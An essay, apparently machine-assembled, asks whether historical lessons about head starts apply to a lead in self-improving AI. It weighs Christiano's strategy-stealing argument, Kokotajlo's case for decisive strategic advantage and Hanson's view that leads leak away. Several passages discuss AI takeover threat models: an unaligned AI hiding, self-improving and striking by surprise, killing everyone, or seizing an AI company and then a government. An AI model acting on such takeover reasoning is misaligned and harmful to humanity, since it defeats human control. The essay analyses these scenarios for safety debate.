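# Do historical lessons about early leads apply to self-improving AI?

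## What a head start is and how history is used to judge one

A head start is an advantage in resources or capability that an actor holds before its rivals enter the contest. The first group to build a very capable AI would have one, but researchers disagree about how long it would last. No contest between such systems has finished yet, so forecasters reason from the history of wars, empires, firms and the spread of weapons.

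In the practical scenario behind the question, a group has an aligned AI, one that does what its developers or humanity intend. The group also controls most of the world's compute, the hardware and running time available to train and run AI systems. Later, an unaligned AI appears elsewhere, with aims of its own and perhaps one per cent of the compute. The group is the incumbent because it already leads when this challenger appears.

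If that position is durable, the incumbent can tolerate a lot of reckless AI development elsewhere, because its own AI can find and contain dangerous systems as they appear. If the position erodes, or if a small challenger can do irreparable harm despite it, then someone has to stop others from building dangerous AI at all. That would mean monitoring everyone who owns enough chips to build it, and probably using force against those who refuse to stop.

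Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considers the pessimistic case. Herd guesses that the first AGIs (AIs that can do most of what people can do) will follow their owners' orders. The owners could then attempt a "pivotal act", an action that prevents anyone else from building more AGIs. If AI progress is fairly gradual, they would have to use conventional means, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring for new ones, and the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. If they hold back, more and more owners get AGIs. Herd likens this to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, though all would do better if nobody did. In this scenario, someone eventually orders an AGI to hide, improve itself, build its own factories and attack, and the first to attack probably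 wins.

Herd's attacker is an AI that obeys a vicious owner, not an unaligned AI. The incumbent's position is much the same either way, because the latecomer attacking it accepts no limits, while the incumbent does accept some.

A commenter on the essay argued that if whoever attacks first wins, the leader can go first too, and its pivotal act should succeed. But if pivotal acts are too hard, even a victorious attacker can't keep the next AI from displacing it. Herd conceded that the same capabilities serve for both attacks and pivotal acts, but doubted that decent people would use them in time, since a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody. Scrupulous leaders would delay, and the worst actor would move first. After further discussion, Herd came to expect that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act anyway, whether or not it was risky. The commenter seems right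 about capability, but Herd's answer makes the outcome depend on the leader's willingness to act, which measures of its lead don't capture.

Other obstacles are similar. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects well-behaved AGIs to fail as defenders in many scenarios, partly because attack may be easier than defence and partly because people may not trust the good AGIs enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) adds that a defensive AI under human control cannot break the law, because the people and companies it answers to must obey it. An incumbent with 99 per cent of the compute may therefore be forbidden to do what a challenger with the other 1 per cent does freely.

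### Three measures of a lead

Writers use "lead" for several quantities and switch between them. Lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Lead in level is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. Share of resources is the fraction of total compute, money or staff that an actor holds.

Different measures of a lead can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, one AI developer scores 100 on an index of capability and another scores 50. Both double their score every twelve months, and the leader owns 90 of the world's 100 units of compute, while the follower owns 10. Two years later, AI systems have sped up AI research, and both developers double their score every three months. The leader now scores 3,200 and has 180 units of compute, while the follower scores 800 and has 60. The leader's score has gone from twice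 the follower's to four times. But at their current rates of growth, the follower would need only six months to reach the leader's present score, down from twelve, and the leader's share of their combined compute has fallen from 90% to 75%.

| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (leader, follower) | 100 and 50 | 3,200 and 800 |
| Time to double | 12 months | 3 months |
| Lead in time | 12 months | 6 months |
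| Lead in level | 2 | 4 |
| Leader's share of compute | 90% | 75% |

The follower has halved its delay and gained a larger share of the compute, yet the leader is now four times as capable as the follower, up from twice. If the lead in time is *T* months and the follower doubles its capability every *d* months, the lead in level, or the ratio of their capabilities, is 2^(*T*/*d*). At the start, the follower was 12 months behind and doubling every 12 months, so the ratio was 2^(12/12) = 2. Two years later, it is 6 months behind and doubling every 3 months, so the ratio is 2^(6/3) = 4. Slower progress lowers the ratio, so with a doubling time of 24 months, a 12-month lead makes the leader only about 1.4 times as capable.

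Claims that a very short lead could be decisive depend on this arithmetic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions, quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it plausible that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He is in effect assuming that *d* becomes very small. Someone who expects *d* to stay near a year can agree that the lead is a few months without thinking it decisive.

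Which measure matters depends on what the incumbent has to do. To repair the world's software before a rival gets an AI that can break into it, the incumbent needs calendar time. If two systems are trying to outwit each other directly, level probably matters most. Share of compute becomes important when the outcome depends on how many copies of an AI each side can run at once. A historical case may be evidence about one of these measures but not the others.

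### Arguing from a past case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form of the argument. A source (here, the past case) resembles a target (the present case) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The premises can all be true and the conclusion false, so the argument can support its conclusion but not prove it. Sometimes it shows only that the conclusion is worth investigating.

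The things compared need not look alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which "the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements". So a comparison between an empire and an AI developer does not fail just because one has soldiers and the other has data centres, but causes must lead to effects in the same way in both.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Amadori and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, which says that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The argument is that a similarly wide gap in technology could bring a similarly crushing victory. But in the case of the aligned incumbent, the same episode can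 point the other way. The Aztecs were the established power, with the land and far greater numbers, and the Spaniards were a small party of newcomers. The leader won if we measure the lead by military technology, but lost if we measure it by share of local resources. The lesson also depends on what caused the conquest. If it was weapons, the comparison may carry over to AI, but if it was epidemic disease or the help of local allies, the AI case needs some counterpart to those.

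According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Mary Hesse built this demand into her account of analogy in science. She distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses between source and target, from vertical relations, the connections between features within each. Her causal condition requires the vertical relations to be causal, so that the shared features help to produce the feature one wants to infer. Her no-essential-difference condition rules out an analogy if the target is found to lack something essential to how the source works. For example, physicists once made good progress by treating heat as a fluid, which is conserved as it flows. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard.

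The number of similarities between two cases doesn't by itself show whether a lesson from one applies to the other, because some similarities may count against it. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But ancient Mars was probably the better place for life, because cold works against life. Similarly, a past empire and a present AI developer might share a feature, such as great size, that helped one and hinders the other.

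We can therefore test any historical claim about leads by identifying the mechanism that made the past lead last or fade, then asking whether that mechanism operates among AI systems. The early Cold War is a good test case because *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), suggests it may be the closest historical analog to the present. Herd also counts the nuclear standoff as evidence against his own scenario, though he notes that the world has survived it so far with only nine participants. One mechanism that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other was the missile submarine, which deters because an enemy cannot find it. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast, which they offer as an illustration rather than a forecast. If anything like it happened, submarines might no longer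 be safe from detection, and that source of stability would weaken. The Cold War would then give less reassurance about an AI contest, but it would not follow that such a contest must end in war.

The test requires knowledge of the target, which does not exist yet. Biologists who extrapolate from animals to people face the same problem. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on their methods, lists as one of two basic challenges establishing that a model is suitable "given only limited information about the target". The paper's remedy, comparative process tracing, develops the approach of comparing mechanisms. For AI the comparison can at least begin, because researchers can already study some of the relevant steps, such as how a rival obtains a method or how long it takes to copy a trained system.

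People do sometimes reason well from a pattern whose cause they do not know. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, and the encyclopedia cites his argument as a reason to think Hesse's causal condition is too strict. Likewise, if leads had faded in hundreds of unrelated contests, that pattern would deserve some weight even if no one had explained it. But Franklin could propose an experiment to check his guess, while a group deciding whether to let others build AI may not get a second try.

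A bare pattern also depends heavily on which past cases go into it. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the resulting quarrel "reference class tennis". One writer had classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he scored at a historical success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with rare jumps to a faster mode of growth, of which he counted about four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Both could call their forecasts historical. Yudkowsky had already complained, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), that people tend to choose analogies after they have settled on the conclusion. He was discussing when AI would arrive, but the complaint applies just as well to arguments about leads.

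### Growth, spread and domination

Most of the disagreement about AI leads concerns two opposing processes. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. Amadori and colleagues report the conjecture that once AI does most or all of the research, the supply of human experts no longer limits progress, and any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. This gap is best read as a difference in capability, since a follower could stay exactly six months behind even as the gap grew. Whether self-improvement would behave this way is a question for growth models.

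Diffusion is the spread of a technology or skill from those who have it to those who do not, and it shrinks leads. Rivals can learn a method from published research or steal it. Pruet and colleagues list diffusion pathways among the characteristics of AI most likely to affect international security because they "shape how fast advantages erode".

A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an advantage large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. Amadori and colleagues note that an actor who had one could stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by attack, and so make its dominance permanent. The size of an advantage is separate from how long it lasts. A firm can dominate its market for decades without coming close to such power, while a lead of a few months might be enough if its holder acted before the lead faded.

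People who use history to judge head starts fall roughly into three camps. Some hold that actors with more resources have usually kept their position, and that an incumbent with most of the compute should too, since it can copy whatever works for its challenger (the strategy-stealing argument). Others expect leads to shrink, as they did for earlier technologies, because knowledge and tools spread and followers catch up. Still others think self-improving AI has no historical precedent, so we can learn little about it from earlier leads, whether they lasted or not. Hanson defended the second view and Yudkowsky the third in a long exchange of blog posts that began in 2008 and later became a book.

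## The view that history favours whoever is ahead

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect an incumbent with most of the resources to keep them. Suppose that humans with aligned AI hold 99% of the world's computers, land, minerals and other resources, and an unaligned AI holds 1%. The humans can divide into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and every coalition can use whatever strategy the unaligned AI uses to gain influence. All 100 groups then have equal resources and the same strategy, so each should expect the same result, and the human coalitions together should expect to keep 99%.

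A historical claim about incumbents needs a mechanism, and Christiano's idea is a plausible one, though he did not derive it from history. If rich empires and large firms have tended to stay on top, it may be because they could adopt whatever worked for their smaller rivals.

An incumbent that can't do this can lose its lead even if it starts with a large share. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, which explains the strategy-stealing argument, gives the example of an investor who loses $50 out of $100 to a rival firm. If the rival triples its money every year while the investor only doubles it, the rival ends up with nearly all the wealth. A bigger starting share only delays this. At the same growth rates, an investor who starts with $99 against the rival's $1 falls behind in the twelfth year. According to the strategy-stealing argument, the investor can avoid this, because whatever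 triples the rival's money can triple the investor's too.

The name comes from game theory. In many two-player games the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy, and they can't both win. This argument doesn't require either player to watch and imitate the other. Christiano likewise imagines the aligned AI finding good strategies by the same kind of search as the unaligned AI, using the same knowledge, rather than copying moves it has observed.

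The premise, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that serves many different goals, as money and compute do. Humans need it because they have not yet worked out what they want in the long run, while an unaligned AI may have one fixed goal. Christiano used the premise, without claiming it is true, to find problems that researchers would have to solve to make it true. He listed eleven ways it could fail, including that nobody learns how to build an aligned AI that thinks as well as an unaligned one.

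### What the mathematics guarantees

The division into 99 coalitions rests on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Players compete for shares of a fixed total, which represents control of the world's resources. The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on which strategies are played, regardless of who plays them. If a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* greater than 1, it can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total, given the other players' strategies. With *k* = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the total.

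To prove this, Taylor divides the majority into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the minority, and has each group choose its actions at random with the same probabilities as the minority. By symmetry, each group has the same expected share as the minority. The total is 1 and includes at least *k* of these equal shares, so the minority's expected share is at most 1/*k*, and the majority gets the rest.

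The majority needs no special insight into how the world works, because if the minority bets on a resource of uncertain value, the majority's groups make the same bet. Each group only has to coordinate as well as the minority does. This matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it.

A smaller majority gets a weaker guarantee. In a comment on the theorem, a reader pointed to games in which a coalition with just under two thirds of the players cannot secure more than half of the total. So a developer with 60% of the world's compute could not rely on keeping 60%, even if every other assumption held.

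The theorem also assumes that the minority's strategy is known and that what works for one player works for another. In reality, the best way to gain resources depends on a player's position and existing resources. An imitator would therefore have to copy a general method for turning its own circumstances into resources. Taylor says it is not obvious how to extract such a method from another agent's behaviour.

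### Where copying fails

A surprise strike can defeat an incumbent that would win a long competition. If the challenger's first serious move destroys the incumbent's ability to respond, it doesn't help that the incumbent could have made the same move. The incumbent could strike first, but only if it knew where the challenger was and was willing to attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* distinguishes two ways an AI might attack by surprise. In one, an AI already in wide use works its way into important systems before launching a coordinated attack. In the other, an AI attacks before anyone has deployed it, in a "blitz" that exploits existing weaknesses in the world's defences.

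The attacker may also need to succeed only once, because victory in any one of the domains that *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* covers (cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure) could be enough to break the defences in all of them. An incumbent might match its challenger in computer security and still lose to an engineered disease. Humans and AIs are also vulnerable to different things. A pandemic or a food shortage would kill people and leave an AI's computers running, so the humans can't gain by using the same weapon. This violates the symmetry in Taylor's theorem, because the result of an action depends on who takes it.

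Hiding does not by itself make a small AI an exception, because a hidden AI with 1% of the world's resources still has only 1% if it grows no faster than everyone else. It becomes a threat if it is hiding a better method of growth or preparations for an attack. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this to a hedge fund that keeps its trading methods secret so that a larger fund can't copy them. Knowing a method in outline may not be enough to copy it. If the small fund makes its money by training a model on financial data, the larger fund needs competent engineers to do the same, unless it obtains the source code and the data.

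Christiano answers that an aligned AI can find the hidden strategy for itself. But this works only if humans let their AI plan as freely as the challenger does. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program can see that it keeps getting better positions, but can't match it without letting an equally strong program choose the moves. Similarly, humans who insist on understanding every step of the plan will miss strategies they can't understand. They may have good reasons to insist, but a challenger of equal size will probably outplay them.

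Other strategies serve only some goals. An AI that wants paperclips might turn all its resources into paperclips. Humans wouldn't want or need to copy this, because it uses up influence instead of gaining more. If such an AI holds 1% of the world's resources, the loss is limited to that 1%. But killing everyone could increase the AI's influence, and humans can't increase theirs that way. An AI might even choose methods that cause enormous suffering because it expects humans to refuse to use them.

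The hedge fund explanation suggests copying the AI's way of thinking instead of its actions. An aligned AI could reason its way to the same plan for killing everyone. The humans would have no use for the plan, but they might use what they learned to prevent it. That would work only if defence is feasible, which the 99-coalition argument doesn't establish.

The argument is therefore strongest for slow, open competition, such as economic growth. It provides good reason to think that an unaligned AI won't gradually outgrow an aligned incumbent with 99% of the compute, but much less reason to think that the incumbent would survive an attack.

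### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

Christiano has also said that AI will transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, since other projects would always be close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the forecast but not the conclusion. A soft takeoff is a gradual one, with many projects contributing. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world if it chose to. An unaligned AI might do so, while a project with an aligned AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI.

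His argument begins by imagining Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for the military power of countries, including countries from different years. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have been rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. So a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them.

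He supports this mainly with examples of weapons. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after navies adopted iron-hulled steamships, and he thinks a single ship of a new type could beat a whole fleet of the old type. Fighter planes would win against planes from 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries also conquered much larger ones during the colonial era. He thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not opposed it.

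These examples show that a wide gap in technology can be decisive, but no country ever had such a gap over all of its rivals. In the battleship era, new ships could make old ones worthless, but a commenter recalled that a better design gave little lasting advantage, because every country with enough industry switched to the new type and the race started again.

The next step is to adjust for speed. If progress is 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, three years bring as much change as 30 years did then. If it is 100 times as fast, about three and a half months are enough. So a lead of between three and a half months and three years should be decisive, depending on the speed of progress.

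Kokotajlo then argues that leads of this length are common. He thought a gap of about a year was normal between technology projects, especially the rare ones with enormous funding. More recent forecasts are less favourable to his argument. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the leading company's two strongest rivals are only one month behind at the start of 2027. The scenario is fictional, but AI Futures Project based it on the close competition it saw at the start of 2026. For a one-month lead to match 30 years of the Industrial Revolution, progress would have to be 360 times as fast, well beyond Christiano's range.

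The last step in the argument is that secrecy can preserve a lead. Each project in Kokotajlo's simple model discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes them or hoards them. A project can use its own hoarded ideas plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard therefore has access to the most ideas, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. This answers the objection that a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. If the leader adds to its hoard slightly faster than the others, its lead in ideas grows. The effect is stronger if having more ideas helps a project discover new ones.

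He doesn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with research, because projects would still consist of people in human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he points out that a whole economy is much harder to seal than an AI project.

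In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and stop sharing their discoveries. The leader begins a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months. He says those six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give only 5 to 50. At the slow end of Christiano's forecast, the leader falls far short of the 30 years it needs. It reaches 30 only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

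### Germany in 1910

To illustrate how much 30 years could matter, Kokotajlo imagined moving all of Germany from 1939 back to 1910. He thought it would be about 400 points stronger than the entire world of that time. A commenter objected that it would also lose the trade and supply networks on which its army depended. Germany in 1939 got goods from the Soviet Union that tsarist Russia couldn't have provided. Its tanks would have won battles at first, but it didn't have enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish conquering western Europe, and the factories and refineries of 1910 couldn't have made up the difference.

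Kokotajlo replied that Germany could seize western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed, or reorganise within a year or two and then conquer the world. The commenter didn't think captured industry would help much, because by the First World War armies used such different guns and railway gauges that they could no longer simply take over the enemy's supplies. Kokotajlo conceded that the commenter might be right and said he was no historian.

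The objection is sound, but it weakens the example more than the argument. A country that had developed 1939 technology by 1910 would have had to build the industry to produce it along the way. An AI project would likewise have found suppliers as it developed its technology. Still, a lead in technology isn't enough by itself, because a project could have much better AI and still depend on chips, electricity and trade that other people control.

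The commenter also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real example of what he considered a gap of about 30 years. Most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the Soviet war there, which ended in 1989. The invasion still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI. The example seems most relevant to an aligned incumbent that wants to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI, since that requires lasting control over what people do, which superior weapons may not provide.

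### Companies and countries

If a project hoarded its ideas, other countries might unite against it and refuse to share theirs. Kokotajlo answered that this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a small number of talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage, although only a few people would control it.

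Christiano's main objection was that a company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on developing more, while a company that keeps everything secret has to rely on investors. Kokotajlo had pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing, by his estimate, about a billion dollars a year. But in an economy growing as fast as the scenario requires, an investor who can afford the leading project this year may be unable to afford it in three years. The secretive company would then fall behind even if none of its ideas leaked.

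A company could get around this by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Or a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, whose budget would grow as fast as the economy. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. So they disagreed mostly about companies, and the historical argument fits governments better because it is about countries.

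### The mistake about hoarded ideas

A few months after writing his essay, Kokotajlo found a mistake in it that none of its critics had noticed. He had measured leads sometimes in hoarded ideas and sometimes in years, as if one always increased with the other.

Suppose the leader has kept 30 ideas secret and its rivals find 10 ideas a year. The rivals need three years to reach the leader's present position. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they find 100 ideas a year and need only 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

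He explained this by imagining two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first. The same happens if every project keeps everything to itself. The leader has more ideas, so it finds new ones faster and its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same.

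Suppose that 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The wind represents public research, which every project can use. The distance between the cars grows only slightly, while the gap in time shrinks a lot. If the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public and 10 its own, then in a year the number of ideas only it has grows from 30 to 40. But a rival that makes no discoveries of its own still gains 90 public ideas a year, so it could gain 40 in a little over five months. The leader had a three-year lead when progress was slow, and it has lost most of that lead even though none of its ideas leaked.

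This wouldn't matter if the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrank even faster, but that lead shrinks at the same rate. The table assumes that rivals found 10 ideas a year during the Industrial Revolution, when, by his estimate, a country needed to be 30 years ahead.

| Speed of progress | Ideas rivals find each year | What 30 hoarded ideas are worth | Lead in time needed | Hoarded ideas needed |
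|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the Industrial Revolution | 10 | 3 years | 30 years | 300 |
| 10 times as fast | 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 300 |
| 100 times as fast | 1,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years | 300 |

To become dominant, the leader has to increase its hoard from 30 ideas to 300, and acceleration does not change that. Kokotajlo said that maintaining a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century. He concluded that the more widely AI progress is distributed among projects, the less likely any of them is to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

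### If power depends on ideas

A commenter asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that it might. His model had assumed that power depended on the lead in time, but also that the time required would shrink as progress sped up. In the table, these assumptions together amount to a fixed requirement of 300 ideas. If that is right, the shrinking lead in time does not in itself reduce the leader's power, and each idea the leader hoards brings it closer to its goal.

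How quickly the leader builds a hoard of 300 ideas depends on its share of all research. Suppose progress is 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so that the world produces 1,000 ideas a year, and that nothing leaks and nobody else hoards. A leader that makes 10% of the discoveries adds 100 ideas a year to its hoard and reaches 300 in 2.7 years. A leader that makes 30% needs about 11 months. If progress is only 10 times as fast, the first leader needs 27 years and the second needs nine. This fits Kokotajlo's later guess that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

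The number of ideas may be the wrong measure, though. Suppose everyone has 100 public ideas and the leader has 30 private ones as well. Later there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has 130 private ones. If each idea adds the same amount to a project's capability, the leader goes from 1.3 times as capable as its rivals to 1.13 times, so its relative lead shrinks. If each idea instead makes a project 1% more capable, the leader goes from about 1.35 times as capable to about 3.6 times. The commenter's suggestion saves the argument only in the second case.

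History could help decide between these possibilities. If the number of years needed for a decisive lead fell in step with the rise in ideas discovered each year, that would support measuring power by ideas. Kokotajlo thought that for most of human history a 30-year lead was not enough, but that it became enough during the Industrial Revolution, which gives this measure some support. But he didn't have data on how the required lead had changed, and said that finding some would be a striking confirmation.

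### What is left of the argument

Kokotajlo still believes that a 30-year lead was decisive after the Industrial Revolution, and that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. He also maintained that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common, though the one-month gaps in the 2026 scenario count against this. He gave up the claim that the leader would probably keep such a lead through a soft takeoff.

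He still thought a decisive advantage is more likely with AI than it was in the past, because leaks and spying probably won't speed up as much as research does. But he was no longer sure this would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads. He was puzzled that his corrected model seemed inconsistent with his reading of history, in which sudden takeovers have happened many times and power has become more concentrated. That reading was only an impression, since he hadn't counted cases, but he was right not to discard it just because it conflicted with a simple model.

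One explanation he considered is that small groups often take control of large ones from within. He thought AIs were more likely to take over an AI company first than to help it fight a war against the United States government. In his scenario, the company would then take over the government through lobbying and activism, both made more effective by AI. This would require a lead in persuasion and political skill, not a 30-year lead over the whole world. An aligned incumbent's 99% of the compute would give it little protection against this kind of attack, because whoever took over the incumbent would also get the compute.

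## The view that leads leak away, as they did for earlier technologies

Kokotajlo's argument depends on the leader keeping most of its discoveries to itself. The economist Robin Hanson thinks innovators have rarely managed this since the invention of farming. He therefore expects the gains from AI to spread across the world instead of staying with one project.

Hanson thinks the world economy may be approaching another of its rare jumps to a faster mode of growth, after which it could double every few months. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counts farming and industry among the earlier jumps, but not fire, writing or computers. He attributes the steady growth between jumps to innovations being "typically tiny compared to the world economy", as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay by one of his critics. So he agrees with many people who worry about AI that growth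 could become extremely fast, but he disagrees that one group would own it.

### Who gained from farming and industry

*Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) and the posts that followed it compared how unequally competitors fared in past transitions. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. The transitions to farming and industry were much less one-sided, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking far more easily by then.

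He listed about fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap grows if competitors start with unequal resources, if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if firms buy from each other, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains, or if competitors can see what the best one is doing. Shared standards make leaks more useful. For instance, an AI developer that learns of a rival's training method can use it sooner if both have similar chips and software.

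The Industrial Revolution fits this view well if we compare firms. Thousands of firms used steam power and machine tools, and none came close to ruling the world. It fits less well if we compare countries, and badly if we compare continents, since the industrial countries of Europe conquered much of the rest of the world. Their methods spread quickly to neighbours with similar skills and institutions, and slowly to everyone else. AI developers that hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers resemble firms in one country. If governments cut their developers off from those in other countries, the comparison with continents would fit better.

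### Small innovations and large steps

Hanson's favourite test case is Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who realised by 1962 that computers would let people build tools for improving their other tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and email. The team came about as close as any real group to UberTool, a firm Hanson had imagined that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

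Hanson doubts that a few more key ideas would have saved Engelbart's project, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools never redesigned the brains of the people using them, while an AI could redesign itself.

Hanson makes the same point with the example of industry, which needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who knew that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have wrongly imagined a single blacksmith forging it. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, because it is our name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts. On this view, a single project would have to improve thousands of parts faster than the rest of the world combined.

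Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas weakens that last step, since a leader can use everyone's public ideas as well as its own. Hanson's better point, which Christiano also made, is that a project hiding its improvements gives up the money it could have earned by selling them.

Hanson also proposed a way to measure whether AI research comes in unusually large lumps. Important papers attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. In most disciplines, though, the distribution has almost the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected machine learning to follow the same pattern. He offered this test after Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded human knowledge of the game of Go and played better without it. Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence of the usual size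 of advances, just as one large earthquake is for earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

The citation test is weaker than it looks. Hanson noted that citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field rather than on how large its advance is, in which case every field would show the same pattern. Small innovations can also add up to a large step. The improvements that led to the first atomic bomb did not make any existing weapon more powerful, but together they produced one with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Hanson accepts nuclear weapons as an exception. We need to know whether AI has similar thresholds, and we can't learn that by counting the innovations that lead up to them.

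People have predicted similar domination before. Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giants that ran everything. He likens this to the common expectation that wars will end in one world empire. Neither has happened. But governments have sometimes broken up monopolies, and Hanson lists antitrust as one of his factors. Antitrust would not protect against a developer that had become stronger than its government.

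By 2022 large AI models had made striking progress, and people urged Hanson to reconsider. In *Foom Update* (2022), he conceded that a system's basic design now seemed to matter substantially, though perhaps no more than it had in earlier AI. He added that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he called weak evidence against a runaway leader. Some of his other forecasts now look doubtful. He guessed that human-level AI was at least a century away (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*), and he expected computer copies of human brains to arrive first. His argument about leads doesn't depend on these forecasts, because a technology can leak whenever it arrives.

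In 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-built AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. In 2023 his own estimate was still below 1%, because the scenario needs a technology that arrives as one very large advance, improves abilities broadly and stays secret within one project for a long time. He argued that each of these properties is rare, so all three together should be rarer.

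If each property occurred one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But they may not be independent. A project that stumbled on a large, general improvement in AI would have an unusually strong reason to keep it secret, so the second and third properties make each other more likely. The combination is therefore rarer than any one property, but perhaps not by much.

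### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano argues along similar lines but expects AI sooner. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's forecast of a change like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so annual growth would rise from about 3% to 19% before it reached 100%.

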